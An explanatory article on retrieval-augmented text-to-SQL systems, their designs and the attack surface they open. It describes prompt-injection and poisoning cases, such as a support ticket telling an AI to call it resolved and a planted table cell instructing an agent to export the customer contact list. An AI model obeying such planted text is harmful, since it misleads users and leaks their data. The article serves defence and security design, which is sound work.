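# Retrieval-augmented text-to-SQL systems and their attack surface

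## What SQL, retrieval and prompt injection are

A retrieval-augmented text-to-SQL system lets people ask a database questions in ordinary language. The system first looks up stored text that may help, such as a definition of "revenue" or a description of a table. It passes this text and the question to a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model then translates the question into SQL, the query language most business databases use. A sales manager who knows no SQL can ask for last month's best customers and get a list. This creates a security risk because outsiders may have written some of the text the model reads, and the model can treat that text as instructions. Understanding how this can lead to a harmful query requires some background on databases, retrieval and two attacks with similar names but quite different remedies, SQL injection and prompt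 injection.

### A small shop database

Take an imaginary online shop that keeps its records in three tables. Each table has named columns, and each row holds one record.

```
customers        (id, name, email, city)
orders           (id, customer_id, ordered_on, total, status)
support_tickets  (id, customer_id, assigned_to, message)
```

The column `customer_id` links an order or a ticket to a customer. In `support_tickets`, `assigned_to` holds the login name of the employee who handles the ticket, and `message` holds whatever the customer typed into the shop's help form. The `orders` table has four rows so far:

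| id | customer_id | ordered_on | total | status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1 | 2026-03-02 | 40.00 | shipped |
| 102 | 2 | 2026-03-05 | 15.50 | refunded |
| 103 | 1 | 2026-03-09 | 22.00 | shipped |
| 104 | 3 | 2026-03-11 | 60.00 | shipped |

To read from a table, a program sends the database a SELECT statement. PostgreSQL's *Querying a Table*, a page from the manual of a widely used open-source database system, divides the statement into the columns to return, the tables to read, and an optional condition that the rows must meet. This one asks for the number and value of every order from customer 1:

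```sql
SELECT id, total
FROM orders
WHERE customer_id = 1;
```

| id | total |
|---|---|
| 101 | 40.00 |
| 103 | 22.00 |

Without the last line, the database would return all four orders. A component called the parser first reads the statement and classifies its parts by the rules of SQL's grammar, always giving the same result for the same statement. Here, `SELECT` is a command word, `orders` is a table name and `1` is a value.

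The schema describes the database's structure, separately from the data stored in it. It includes the names of the tables and columns, the type of value each column holds, and any comments that developers have attached. A comment on `orders.total` might read "in pounds, tax included". These comments are written for people and don't affect how the database runs a query, so nobody has had much reason to treat them as a security matter.

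### Who may read and change what

A database checks a login's privileges to determine what it may do. As PostgreSQL's *Privileges* explains, the login that creates a table normally owns it, and at first only the owner and superusers (administrators who bypass the ordinary checks) can do anything with it. Other logins must be granted privileges. SELECT allows a login to read rows, while INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE allow it to add, change and remove them. If the shop grants an employee called Dana only SELECT on `orders`, she can read every order but can't alter any. The right to delete the whole table, which SQL calls dropping it, belongs to the owner, who can share it only by making another login a member of the role that owns the table.

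Read-only access protects the shop's records from damage but doesn't keep them confidential. A login with SELECT on the whole `customers` table can copy every email address in it.

In practice, Dana never logs in to the database. She uses the shop's web application, which connects to the database with its own login, the service account, for all its users. The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance for developers, recommends a separate account for each web application, with only the privileges that application needs. This keeps one application out of another's tables, but it doesn't separate users of the same application, since requests from Dana and her colleague Tom reach the database under the same login.

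Privileges of this kind usually cover a whole table, or some of its columns. Row-level security goes further and limits which rows a login may see or change. Suppose the shop wants each employee to see only their own tickets:

```sql
ALTER TABLE support_tickets ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_tickets ON support_tickets
    USING (assigned_to = current_user);
```

Here `current_user` stands for the login that sent the query. If Dana connects under her own name and asks for all tickets, the database returns only hers and gives no error about the rest. According to PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, the database applies the test to each row before it applies the conditions in the query, so rewording the query does not bypass it.

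Row-level security is off by default, so any login with the SELECT privilege on a table can read all its rows. Switching it on without writing a policy hides every row. Superusers always bypass these restrictions, and the table's owner normally does too.

This policy does not work by itself when the web application connects through a service account. If the application connects as `shop_app`, then `current_user` is `shop_app` for both Dana and Tom. No ticket has `shop_app` in its `assigned_to` column, so both see an empty list. If `shop_app` owns the table, both see every ticket. Row-level security can distinguish users only if they have separate database logins or if the application passes the database the user's identity in a way the user cannot forge.

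### Prompts and retrieval

A language model receives a text, called the prompt, and continues it. It handles the text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, a program picks one and adds it to the end, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. In a business application, the prompt typically contains the developer's instructions, the user's question, earlier messages and any material the application has looked up. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the model's input as "a single continuous stream of tokens". Developers label the parts with tags, such as one for the user's message and another for outside material, but the tags are also tokens in the stream.

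A model has no information about the shop's returns policy unless the policy was in its training data. Retraining it every time the policy changes would be slow and expensive, and it is much easier to put the relevant passage into the prompt when someone asks. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Stored Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Applications*, a post on the chip-maker's developer site, describes the usual procedure, which for the shop would run as follows.

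1. **Store.** The shop cuts its help pages and internal notes into passages. A second, smaller model, the embedding model, converts each passage into a long list of numbers, built so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The passages and their lists go into a vector store.
2. **Retrieve.** A customer asks, "Can I send back a lamp I bought three weeks ago?" The embedding model converts the question into numbers too, and the vector store returns the passages whose lists lie closest. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists *a* and *b*, treated as arrows: *a*·*b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when they have nothing to do with each other. The winning passage might be "We accept unopened goods up to 30 days after delivery", although it mentions neither lamps nor weeks.
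3. **Add to the prompt.** The application joins its own instructions, the passage and the question into one text and sends it to the model, which answers that the customer can return the lamp if the box is unopened.

In its basic form, the second step tests only for closeness of meaning. It treats a passage by the shop's lawyer the same as one a stranger submitted through a web form, unless the developer adds a filter by source.

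### SQL injection

The older of the two attacks needs no language model. Suppose the shop's staff can look up a customer by name, and a careless developer has written the program so that it builds the SQL by gluing text together:

```
"SELECT name, email FROM customers WHERE name = '" + typed + "'"
```

If someone types `tom`, the database receives a sensible query for customers called tom. OWASP's stock example of an attack is the input `tom' or '1'='1`. The quotation mark after `tom` closes the value early, and the parser reads what follows as part of the command:

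```sql
SELECT name, email FROM customers WHERE name = 'tom' or '1'='1'
```

Since '1' always equals '1', every row meets the condition and the attacker gets the whole customer list. The database ran the query correctly. It received a single string, with nothing to mark where the developer's text ended and the attacker's began.

The remedy is to send the two halves separately. In a parameterised query, also called a prepared statement, the developer writes the SQL in advance with a placeholder where the value will go:

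```sql
SELECT name, email FROM customers WHERE name = ?
```

The database takes this as the complete command and receives the typed text separately, as a value for the placeholder. If the attacker submits the same input as before, the database looks for a customer whose name is literally `tom' or '1'='1` and finds none. The parser never reads the input as SQL, however cunning it is. OWASP strongly discourages the main alternative, escaping, in which the program neutralises quotation marks and other special characters before adding the input to the command. It calls the method frail and will not guarantee that it stops every attack.

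In a parameterised query, a placeholder can stand for a value but not for a table name, a column name or the direction of a sort. Where those must vary, OWASP advises choosing them from a fixed list in the program's code. The method assumes that a developer has set the query's structure before any user types anything.

The method has worked well where that assumption holds. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces SQL injection from its first descriptions in the 1990s to a peak around 2010, and considers it rare in websites today. In its sheet, OWASP still calls such flaws very common. Both consider the method the right remedy, but they disagree about how many developers have applied it.

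### Prompt injection

Prompt injection, a term coined in 2022, is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. In *Words Become SQL*, Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025) classify attacks by how the text reaches the model. In a direct attack, the attacker types the instructions into the chat. For example, a customer might tell a shop's assistant to forget its rules and promise a full refund. In a simple application, the harm mostly stays in that conversation because the attacker is also the one who reads the answer.

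An indirect attack, also called a stored one, plants the text in material that the model will read later, often on behalf of somebody else. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it for interview. In the shop, the obvious place is the help form, where a customer can follow an ordinary complaint with a sentence that tells any AI assistant reading the ticket to describe the matter as resolved. When Dana later asks her assistant to summarise the open tickets, the application copies the messages into the prompt, and the model may well report that this one needs no attention. The attacker has never used Dana's assistant and need not know which model it runs on.

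The shop may have stored that ticket with a correctly parameterised query. The database handled the message as a value both when storing it and when returning it. The message could act as an instruction only once it was in the prompt.

With retrieval, text planted by one person can change the answers other users get. NVIDIA gives the example of an application that answers questions about people's favourite books from a file to which users can contribute. Instead of a title, an attacker submits a passage telling the model to disregard the other evidence and name *The Divine Comedy* as everyone's favourite. Any user whose question retrieves the passage can then get that answer. The planted text need not contain a command. In NVIDIA's medical variant, the attacker adds invented side effects to the notes on a drug, and the model presents them as fact. Putting false or malicious content into a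 store in this way is called poisoning.

Application developers have no counterpart to the parameterised query for language models. They can't separate a model's instructions from the text it reads in a way the model is bound to respect. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes this to natural language having no formal rules like those that let a parser tell code from data in SQL. The same words, "Please mark this ticket as resolved", are an instruction if Dana types them and evidence if a customer wrote them. Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025) draw the same contrast with SQL in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, though unlike OWASP they consider escaping a sufficient remedy for SQL. David C attributes the difficulty to how the model works, since it predicts the next token from all the tokens before it and doesn't treat data separately.

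A developer can make many attacks fail by wrapping a customer's message in markers and telling the model never to obey the text between them. But the warning is more text in the same stream, and its effect depends on the model's training. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such measures as useful engineering that creates no "hard security boundary". Role tags are also a weak guarantee. Ye and colleagues argue that models infer a text's source largely from its style, so outside material written like a user's request can gain a user's authority. In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) proved that no mechanism inside a model can guarantee perfect prevention while instructions and untrusted text share one internal representation without enforced separation.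 Their result does not rule out controls outside the model.

NVIDIA says in its post that developers can prevent stored prompt injection by sanitising what enters the store, much as they would for SQL injection. This is sensible for a field that should contain only a book title, since a program can enforce a length limit or check the entry against a catalogue. It is much less convincing for a support ticket, where customers must be free to write what they like. Filtering for known attack phrases doesn't solve this problem because, as David C points out, an attacker can reword the same instruction in endless ways.

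*Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that OWASP again ranks prompt injection first among the ten main risks in language-model applications, and advises developers to assume that the model's instruction boundary will eventually fail. The ranking reflects practitioners' judgement, since prompt injection would not have made the list on recorded incidents alone. OWASP explains that security teams work hard to stop these attacks, so few clean cases reach public databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers had so far seldom tried.

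David C proposes treating the model as a "confused deputy", an old computer security term for a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. On this view, the developer should ask what the worst outcome would be if the attacker held the model's tools directly. If the assistant can only summarise tickets, the worst outcome is a false summary. If it can also send SQL to the shop's database, the worst outcome depends on which tables the service account can read, whether it can write to them, and whether any row-level policy still applies to it.

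## How retrieval and SQL generation are joined in one system

A model that writes SQL needs to be given the table names, the meanings of the columns and the company's own vocabulary. For the imaginary shop, pasting the three table definitions into every prompt would be enough, but most company databases are larger and less clearly labelled. *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (Rathore, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes COGNI, a system in production at the payments company PayPal. One of its examples is a question about "average order value in EMEA last quarter". The correct SQL divides the sum of `total_payment_volume` by the sum of `transaction_count` and filters on a region that appears as EU, EMEA, MEA or EUROPE depending on the table. Neither column name appears in the question, and a model without this information will often produce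 SQL that runs without an error but returns the wrong figure.

Queries can also fail because the user's wording doesn't match the stored values. In *Tune Genie Agent quality*, part of the manual for Databricks' question-answering product, a user asks for car sales in Florida, but the table holds the abbreviation FL, so a search for "Florida" finds nothing. Snowflake's *Improve literal search to enhance Cortex Analyst responses* describes a user asking about iced tea. A pattern search for "iced" followed by "tea" misses a product named "Ice Tea" and picks up "spiced tea". Other questions use terms that only insiders know. The documentation of Vanna, an open-source text-to-SQL tool, gives the example of an "OTIF score", which a business might define as the percentage of orders delivered on time and in full.

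Putting all of this in every prompt makes the prompt long and expensive when there are hundreds of tables, and irrelevant material can mislead the model. Databricks advises customers to hide unnecessary or confusing columns. Retrieval makes a similar selection automatically for each question.

### Two designs

One design uses retrieval to help the model write SQL. For the shop, the retrieved texts might include these:

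| Retrieved text | Example from the shop | Use to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Schema fragment | `orders (id, customer_id, ordered_on, total, status)` | Names it can use in the SQL |
| Column comment | `orders.total`: "in pounds, tax included" | What a column means |
| Glossary entry | "Revenue: the sum of `orders.total` for shipped orders" | The company's own definition |
| Example pair | "What was our revenue in March?" with its correct SQL | A pattern to copy |
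| Sample cell values | `orders.status`: shipped, refunded | Exact spellings to filter on |

Databricks' *Genie Agents concepts* lists close equivalents of all five among the inputs to its product, Genie, along with general instructions and earlier messages in the chat. Genie selects the examples and columns that look relevant to a question, but applies the general instructions to every question. The conversational agent in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, uses much the same material. Google Cloud's *Conversational analytics overview* advises customers to prioritise example pairs, which it calls verified queries, then glossary entries, then free-text instructions. SQLBot, an open-source product, has a glossary called a terminology library and stores example SQL alongside it. According to IT Brief UK, companies can also feed an internal wiki, which many employees can usually edit, into the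 catalogue that supplies BigQuery's agent with context.

The other design, routing, treats document search and SQL as two ways of answering. A component called the router sends each question to document search, to the SQL writer or to both, and a model writes the answer from whatever comes back. Snowflake's *Cortex Agents (General availability)* (2025) announced the general release of such a system. Its Cortex Analyst tool writes SQL, and its Cortex Search tool finds passages in documents. In Snowflake's example, a user asks about internet outages, and the agent finds call transcripts in which customers complain of them. When the user then asks what percentage of North American customers reported an outage last month, the agent switches to SQL and answers 8.7%.

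Many products contain both designs. Cortex Analyst, for instance, itself retrieves example pairs and cell values before it writes any SQL.

### Finding the right text

The SQL-writing design runs through nine steps. The arrows mark where a system can go back to an earlier one.

```
1  Index the stored texts
2  Embed the question           <-------------+
3  Search for similar texts                   |
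4  Assemble the prompt          <---+         |
5  Generate the SQL                 |         |
6  Run the SQL ------ error --------+         |
7  Read the rows --- data agent continues ----+
8  Write the answer
9  Save the question with its SQL
```

Indexing happens before anyone asks a question. A program puts each glossary entry, table description and example pair into the vector store with its embedding, a list of numbers. Documents need more preparation because someone has to decide where to cut them. COGNI reads slide decks, and its developers found that cutting them at a fixed length separated passages from their deck and section. They now index the deck, the slide and the table or chart as separate levels. Cell values are indexed too. Genie can store up to 1,024 distinct values for each of 120 columns, and an author has to refresh them when new values appear in the table.

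COGNI's embedding model represents each text by 3,072 numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic of the search. Suppose the shop's sales manager asks for "revenue in the north last quarter", and the embedding model turns this into (2, 2, 1). The shop has four glossary entries:

| Glossary entry | Its numbers | Cosine similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | (6, 3, 2) | 0.95 |
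| North | (2, 6, 3) | 0.90 |
| Active customer | (3, 2, 6) | 0.76 |
| Returns window | (−2, 3, 6) | 0.38 |

For the first entry, the cosine is (2×6 + 2×3 + 1×2) / (3 × 7), or 20/21, where 3 and 7 are the lengths of the two vectors. Top-k selection ranks the entries by cosine and keeps the *k* highest. With *k* = 2, the entries for revenue and the north go into the prompt.

Too small a *k* may leave a definition the model needs out of the prompt, while too large a *k* fills the prompt with irrelevant text, because top-k selection returns *k* texts even when none is relevant. Some systems therefore also require a minimum similarity. By default, Vanna returns up to ten past queries with a similarity of at least 0.7, according to documentation that the project labels an AI-generated placeholder. The same rule applied to the shop's glossary would still include the entry for active customers, which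 is irrelevant to the question.

Embeddings also handle abbreviations poorly. To a PayPal analyst, TPV is a specific measure, and a passage that merely resembles the question in meaning is no substitute for one that contains those letters. COGNI therefore runs a keyword search in parallel and merges the two rankings by a formula called reciprocal rank fusion:

score = 0.7 / (60 + rank by meaning) + 0.3 / (60 + rank by keywords)

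The formula for combining the meaning and keyword searches uses only each passage's ranks, so the developers need not reconcile scores on different scales. A passage ranked first by meaning and tenth by keywords scores 0.01576, slightly less than the 0.01587 for one ranked third in both. A language model then rescores the leading passages for relevance and factual fit, so it reads the retrieved text before the model that writes the answer does.

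### From prompt to answer

Retrieval has now found the two glossary entries. The shop's program adds the relevant tables, the column comment, the known status values and a similar past question, and sends the model this prompt:

```
Write one PostgreSQL query that answers the question.
Use only the tables and columns listed. Return only the SQL.

Tables
  customers (id, name, email, city)
  orders (id, customer_id, ordered_on, total, status)
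    total: in pounds, tax included
    customer_id: refers to customers.id

Definitions
  Revenue: the sum of orders.total for shipped orders.
  North: customers in Leeds, Manchester or Newcastle.

Values
  orders.status: shipped, refunded

Worked example: "What was our revenue in March?"
  SELECT SUM(total) FROM orders
  WHERE status = 'shipped'
    AND ordered_on >= '2026-03-01' AND ordered_on < '2026-04-01';

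Today's date: 14 May 2026
Question: revenue in the north last quarter
```

The developer wrote the opening lines, the user wrote the last one, and everything between came from a store or from the database. The model replies:

```sql
SELECT SUM(o.total) AS revenue
FROM orders o
JOIN customers c ON c.id = o.customer_id
WHERE c.city IN ('Leeds', 'Manchester', 'Newcastle')
  AND o.status = 'shipped'
  AND o.ordered_on >= '2026-01-01'
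  AND o.ordered_on < '2026-04-01';
```

Say that customer 1 lives in Leeds, customer 2 in Newcastle and customer 3 in Bristol. Orders 101 and 103 meet every condition. Order 102 drops out because the shop refunded it, and order 104 because Bristol is not in the north. The database returns one row:

| revenue |
|---|
| 62.00 |

Both glossary entries are ordinary prose, but they changed the result by determining which rows the query counted. Without the definition of revenue, a model could reasonably include the refunded order and get £77.50. Without the entry for the north, it might search for a city of that name and find no orders.

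Many systems check the SQL before they run it. COGNI's validator uses fixed rules and no language model. The query must begin with SELECT or WITH (a keyword that introduces a named subquery), contain no commands that would destroy tables, and mention only columns that appear in the selected tables' descriptions. Genie and BigQuery's agent allow only read-only queries.

Systems differ in whose permissions they use. Genie checks each query against the data permissions of the person asking, so row-level rules apply to that person, which would not happen with an ordinary service account. However, Databricks collects the sample values in Genie's prompts with the permissions of the employee who set up the agent and shares them with everyone who uses it, though it leaves out tables with row filters and masked columns.

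If the SQL fails, the system can try to repair it. For example, if the model wrote `orders.city` when cities are in the `customers` table, the database would reject the query with an error saying that no such column exists. COGNI puts the failed SQL, the error message and the table descriptions into a new prompt that requests a correction. It allows two quick fixes for slips such as a missing comma. For a deeper error, such as a type mismatch, it regenerates the query with all the earlier errors in the prompt, and stops after three rounds.

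Repair of this kind cannot catch a query that runs but gives the wrong answer, such as the one for £77.50. Databricks offers a separate check called Inspect, which is still in preview. With Inspect, Genie writes smaller queries to test parts of the original query, such as its date range or filter values, then chooses between the original and an improved version.

Finally, a model turns the row into a sentence: "Revenue in the north last quarter was £62.00, counting shipped orders only." To do this, the program has to put the query's result in a prompt. Here the result is a single number, but if the manager had asked about open support tickets, the prompt would have contained the customers' own messages.

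### Saving queries for reuse

The shop can now store the question and its correct query as an example pair. When someone later asks for revenue in the south, the system can retrieve the pair, and the model only has to change the list of cities. In Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst Verified Query Repository*, each pair has a name, a question, the SQL and, optionally, the name of the person who verified it.

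Some systems can use a stored query directly instead of treating it only as a suggestion. Google Cloud describes a verified query as fixed SQL that runs when it matches a user's question. Genie can also use an example query directly, and it marks the answer as verified when it uses the exact text of an example with adjustable parameters. For a less similar question, Genie uses the example as a guide to structure.

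Products also differ in how much a person must do before a pair enters the store. In Snowflake's tool for adding pairs, an employee inspects the SQL and its result, then presses a button to save the pair. Snowflake's *Suggestions for semantic models and views* describes a shortcut in which the system proposes up to ten frequent queries at a time for someone to accept. In Genie, if an author gives an answer a thumbs-up or downloads its results, the system analyses the query and may propose a new definition or link between tables.

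Vanna goes furthest towards automation, since version 2.0 saves every successful interaction to its Tool Memory. Vanna's placeholder documentation describes the saved record as the question, the tool's name and the arguments the model gave it, which for a database tool would include the SQL. If success means only that the query ran, Vanna would also save the version that counts refunds and offer it as an example for the next question about revenue. *AgentSM* (2026) extends the idea to data agents by storing whole sequences of steps and reusing the relevant parts when a new question concerns the same database.

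Reusing stored queries or answers based on similarity search is risky when small differences between questions matter. Rathore and colleagues found that questions about the same measure in the first quarters of 2024 and 2025 often had a cosine similarity above 0.95, as did questions about revenue growth and revenue decline. If the system retrieves an earlier question and its SQL as an example, the model may still correct the dates. A cache returns the stored answer without generating anything, so the user gets last year's figure.

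To avoid this, COGNI reuses an answer only if separate checks also find the same entities, intent and direction of change, and the answer is recent enough. In a test of 200 questions, 54 should have matched a stored answer and 146 should not have. COGNI's cache found 47 of the 54 and made no false matches. A cache that relied on similarity alone, at the same threshold, would have wrongly matched all 146. The developers chose questions meant to fool such a cache, so the comparison is weak evidence of how often it would make false matches in ordinary use.

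### Routing questions and looping back

A router must distinguish questions for the database from questions for the documents. *Learning to Route* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model a list of rules that add points to each option. A request for numbers adds three points to the database, a "how" or "why" question adds three to the documents, and a request for a fact with an explanation adds three to using both. A request for only a definition favours answering from the model's own knowledge. The router picks the option with the most points, so "revenue in the north last quarter" goes to the database.

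Keywords alone would not always be enough to choose between SQL and document retrieval. Rathore and colleagues give the example "What is AOV?", where AOV stands for average order value. The question names a measure, which suggests SQL, but without a period or region it is a request for a definition, which is more likely to be in a slide deck. They trained a small language model to make the choice instead. COGNI sends each question to one path only, and its developers list combining evidence from SQL and documents as an open problem.

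Where a system does use both sources, it can combine them in several ways. *Benchmarking Hybrid Deep Research Across Database Querying and Web Search* (2026) distinguishes three, with a company's battery suppliers as the running example:

- **SQL, then search.** The database supplies the name of the main supplier, and the system searches the news for strikes at that firm.
- **Search, then SQL.** The news reveals which manufacturer is on strike in Rotterdam, and the system puts the name into a SQL condition to add up spending with it.
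- **Both at once.** The database lists approved suppliers, the search lists firms on strike, and the answer consists of the names on both lists.

When search comes before SQL, words from a document end up inside the query. The system in Hu, Zhou and colleagues' *DSL-R1* (2026) joins search and SQL more tightly. It searches emails by meaning and inserts the identifiers of the closest matches into a SQL-style query, which then filters them by sender or date. BigQuery's agent can write SQL that calls a language model, for example to summarise all the reviews of a film, so a model reads the stored text while the query is running.

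A data agent can use these combinations repeatedly. Snowflake's *Cortex Agents* describes an agent that plans, uses tools and reflects on the results in a loop until it is ready to answer. Genie's Agent mode runs several queries and revises its plan after each. It can also read files and outside services such as Google Drive and Slack, which it reaches through connectors.

Suppose the shop has been trading for longer and the manager asks why revenue in the north fell. The agent might first compare cities and find that revenue fell only in Leeds. It might then count refunds in Leeds, see that they doubled, and read the support tickets from customers there. If several mention broken lamps, its next query might look up lamp orders. The manager never mentioned Leeds, refunds or lamps. Each result became part of the prompt for the next step, so text from the tickets helped determine which query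 the agent ran.

Current agents do this unreliably. The same benchmark has 380 tasks that require both SQL and web search, including a harder subset of 120. On that subset, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.2 solved only about 50–54% of tasks at least once in eight attempts, and their average success rate was below 30%. Stronger models have appeared since. Passing a result from one source to the other was harder than running both at once. On the full set, GLM-5.2 solved 93% of the parallel tasks at least once, but only 62% of those that required using a search result in the SQL.

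Training a model on SQL and search as separate tasks does not seem to help. In *HybridResearcher*, Yoon, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on a mix of successful examples from SQL tasks and search tasks, and its score on the hard subset fell from 30.8% to 29.2%. Training on tasks that linked the two skills raised the score by 30 points.

### What retrieval and routing add to accuracy

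Rathore and colleagues tested retrieval methods in the document path of COGNI, a working product, by putting 500 questions about company slides to successive versions of the system. GPT-5 graded the answers for correctness, completeness and relevance. When the system could only look up labelled entities, such as regions and products, it scored 39.7%. Search by meaning raised this to 67.8%, keyword search to 78.3% and the layered index of decks and slides to 88.3%. The developers had not yet compared GPT-5's grades with human ones, but a quirk of the grading is unlikely to explain a gain of almost 49 points.

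COGNI's developers report no run of its SQL path without the table descriptions and definitions, so its results cannot show how much retrieved text improves the SQL. On 100 hand-written questions, it scored 97.8% for choosing the right tables and 84.6% for the SQL itself. Its router matched the reference label on 528 of 563 test questions (93.8%), compared with about 59% for the same model before training. Language models wrote and labelled those questions, and in a manual check of 100, people judged 91% of the labels correct.

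Bai and colleagues tested the choice of source directly. They used two sets of questions about financial reports, TATQA and FinQA, and a general-knowledge set, WikiQA, with 500 sampled questions for evaluation. GPT-4.1-mini answered from documents, from database facts, from both or from neither. A router then chose among those answers, so that any difference came from the choice of source. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

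| Material given to the model | TATQA | FinQA | WikiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 1.0 | 13.8 |
| Documents | 10.0 | 2.8 | 23.6 |
| Database facts | 15.0 | 4.0 | 18.8 |
| Both | 19.0 | 3.0 | 28.0 |
| Source chosen by the router (Qwen2.5) | 22.0 | 5.0 | 30.2 |
| Best source for every question | 26.4 | 6.2 | 39.8 |

Any kind of retrieval was better than none. Bai and colleagues warn that simply combining sources adds noise, and the model got some questions right with one source but wrong with both. In overall accuracy, however, using both sources was worse than using the better single source only on FinQA. The router improved on using both by two or three points, but the gain depended on the routing model. With GPT-4.1-mini as the router, accuracy fell to 18.4% on TATQA and 24.2% on WikiQA, below the accuracy from always using both.

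These results are only loosely relevant to SQL generation, because the database facts came either from generated SQL or from a simple keyword filter. All the scores are also very low. Even if the router had picked the best source every time, the model would have answered nearly three-quarters of the TATQA questions incorrectly.

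## Why joining them gives injected instructions more ways in

The developer is rarely the only person who writes the definitions, examples and documents that help a model write correct SQL. In the shop, the sales team writes the glossary, customers write the support tickets, and suppliers write price lists that an employee uploads. Any place where such text can reach the model's prompt is an entry point. *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) describes an attack surface as the set of ways in which an adversary can enter a system and potentially cause damage. Manadhata and Wing had ordinary software in mind, but their model also covers indirect attacks, in which an attacker writes to a file that the system later reads. A retrieval-augmented text-to-SQL system reads from many places that an attacker could write to.

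### Who can write what the model reads

Few products have all nine of these entry points, and the people behind each one vary with the product's settings.

| Entry point | Who can write to it | When the model reads it | What it can influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Anyone allowed to use the system | At once | The SQL and the answer for that question |
| Glossary entry | Employees with editing or upload rights | When a question resembles it | The SQL for all such questions |
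| Schema comment | Database developers and catalogue editors | When its table looks relevant | Which columns the SQL uses, and how |
| Example pair | Analysts who save queries, or the system itself | When a question resembles the stored one | The structure of the SQL, sometimes all of it |
| Document | Authors of wikis, reports, emails and web pages | When a search returns a passage | The answer, and the SQL if the search comes first |
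| Returned row | Customers, suppliers, anyone who fills in a form | After a query has run | The answer, and the next query if the system loops |
| Uploaded file | The user, or whoever sent the user the file | In that session, or later if the system keeps it | The SQL and the answer |
| Error message | Indirectly, anyone whose data the database quotes | When the system repairs a failed query | The corrected SQL |
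| Saved history | Earlier users, through their questions and answers | Later in the chat, or when a similar question arrives | Later SQL and answers |

Of the text in the model's prompt, only the question always comes from the person asking it. In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who can't alter the model, the program, its policies or the database software. In most of the attacks they study, an outside contributor plants text in data the company will use, and an innocent employee who may never have had contact with the contributor later triggers the attack with an ordinary request.

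More people may be able to write the text a system uses than its developer expects. In Genie, adding an example query requires editing rights on the agent. But Databricks fills in each table's description from the company's shared data catalogue by default, so anyone who can edit a description there can change what Genie reads, unless the agent's author has replaced the text. According to Databricks' *Create and manage a Genie Agent*, when an author adds a table, Genie also looks for popular queries that colleagues have run on it and proposes them as examples. The author has to accept each one, but must click to see the whole of a long query, so they can approve lines they haven't read. A system may also lack permission checks altogether. In SQLBot up to version 1.5.0, any logged-in user could upload glossary entries, according to *CVE-2026-32622 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability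 Database.

Error messages are a less obvious entry point. They often include the value the database could not handle. If a query tries to convert discount codes to numbers and one customer has typed a sentence in that field, the sentence can appear in the error, and the repair step then copies it into the prompt for the corrected SQL. Sampled cell values carry a similar risk. Genie can store values of up to 127 characters to match users' wording to the data, which is long enough for a short instruction. An attacker could therefore plant an instruction through a free-text "city" box on a web form before anyone has asked about cities.

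Text can also move from one entry point to another. Wang and colleagues describe an attacker who uploads a file and asks the agent to convert it and add it to the company's data. The attacker's coworkers who later query that data have no particular reason to suspect that it came from an upload.

### Counting the paths

Suppose the shop starts with two separate programs. One is a chatbot that uses the help pages to answer questions. The other uses a schema written entirely by the developer to turn a question into a single SQL query, then phrases the result as a sentence. For each program, one can trace which texts can affect the SQL and which can affect the answer.

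The chatbot has two paths, question-to-answer and document-to-answer. "Document" here means any text the system retrieves from a store, including glossary entries and example pairs. The SQL program has three paths: question-to-SQL, question-to-answer and row-to-answer. Both programs have question-to-answer, so together they have four distinct paths.

| Source of the text | Path to the SQL | Path to the answer |
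|---|---|---|
| Question | In the SQL program | In both programs |
| Document | Only once they are joined | In the chatbot |
| Returned row | Only once the system loops | In the SQL program |

Joining the programs adds a document-to-SQL path, because retrieved text now enters the prompt that produces the SQL. Neither program had this path before, since the chatbot wrote no SQL and the SQL program read no documents. If the shop also lets a data agent read the rows from one query before it writes the next, this adds a row-to-SQL path, and every source can then affect both outputs.

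Going from four paths to six changes who can influence a live query. In the separate programs, only people allowed to ask questions could affect the SQL. Joining them extends this to everyone who can write to the glossary or the wiki, and the loop extends it to every customer who can submit a ticket. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that an analyst has asked to reconcile fourth-quarter figures. One cell in an `adjustment_note` column, written by an outsider, contains an instruction to also export the full customer contact list. A system that only summarised the rows might repeat that instruction in its answer, but an agent that can still send queries may fetch the list.

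The number of ways in depends on how the system is built. Many plain text-to-SQL programs include column comments in the prompt, and if people other than the developer can edit those comments, something very like document-to-SQL exists even without retrieval. Error repair can create row-to-SQL in a system with no data agent. Text from the searched documents stays out of a question's SQL if a router sends the question either to the documents or to SQL, as COGNI's does, or if the system runs both searches in parallel and combines the results only in the answer. But if the chat history goes into the prompt, a follow-up question can bring a passage from the previous answer into the new SQL.

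A simple count also treats all paths as equal. When Manadhata and Wing compared four versions of Linux, they had no systematic way to weight the features that attackers used, so they weighted them equally. Their later method weighs each resource by the damage an attacker could do with it relative to the effort of gaining access. By that standard, a path from a public web form to an account that can delete tables deserves far more weight than one from a locked glossary to a read-only account. They also warn that a large attack surface does not imply that a system has many vulnerabilities.

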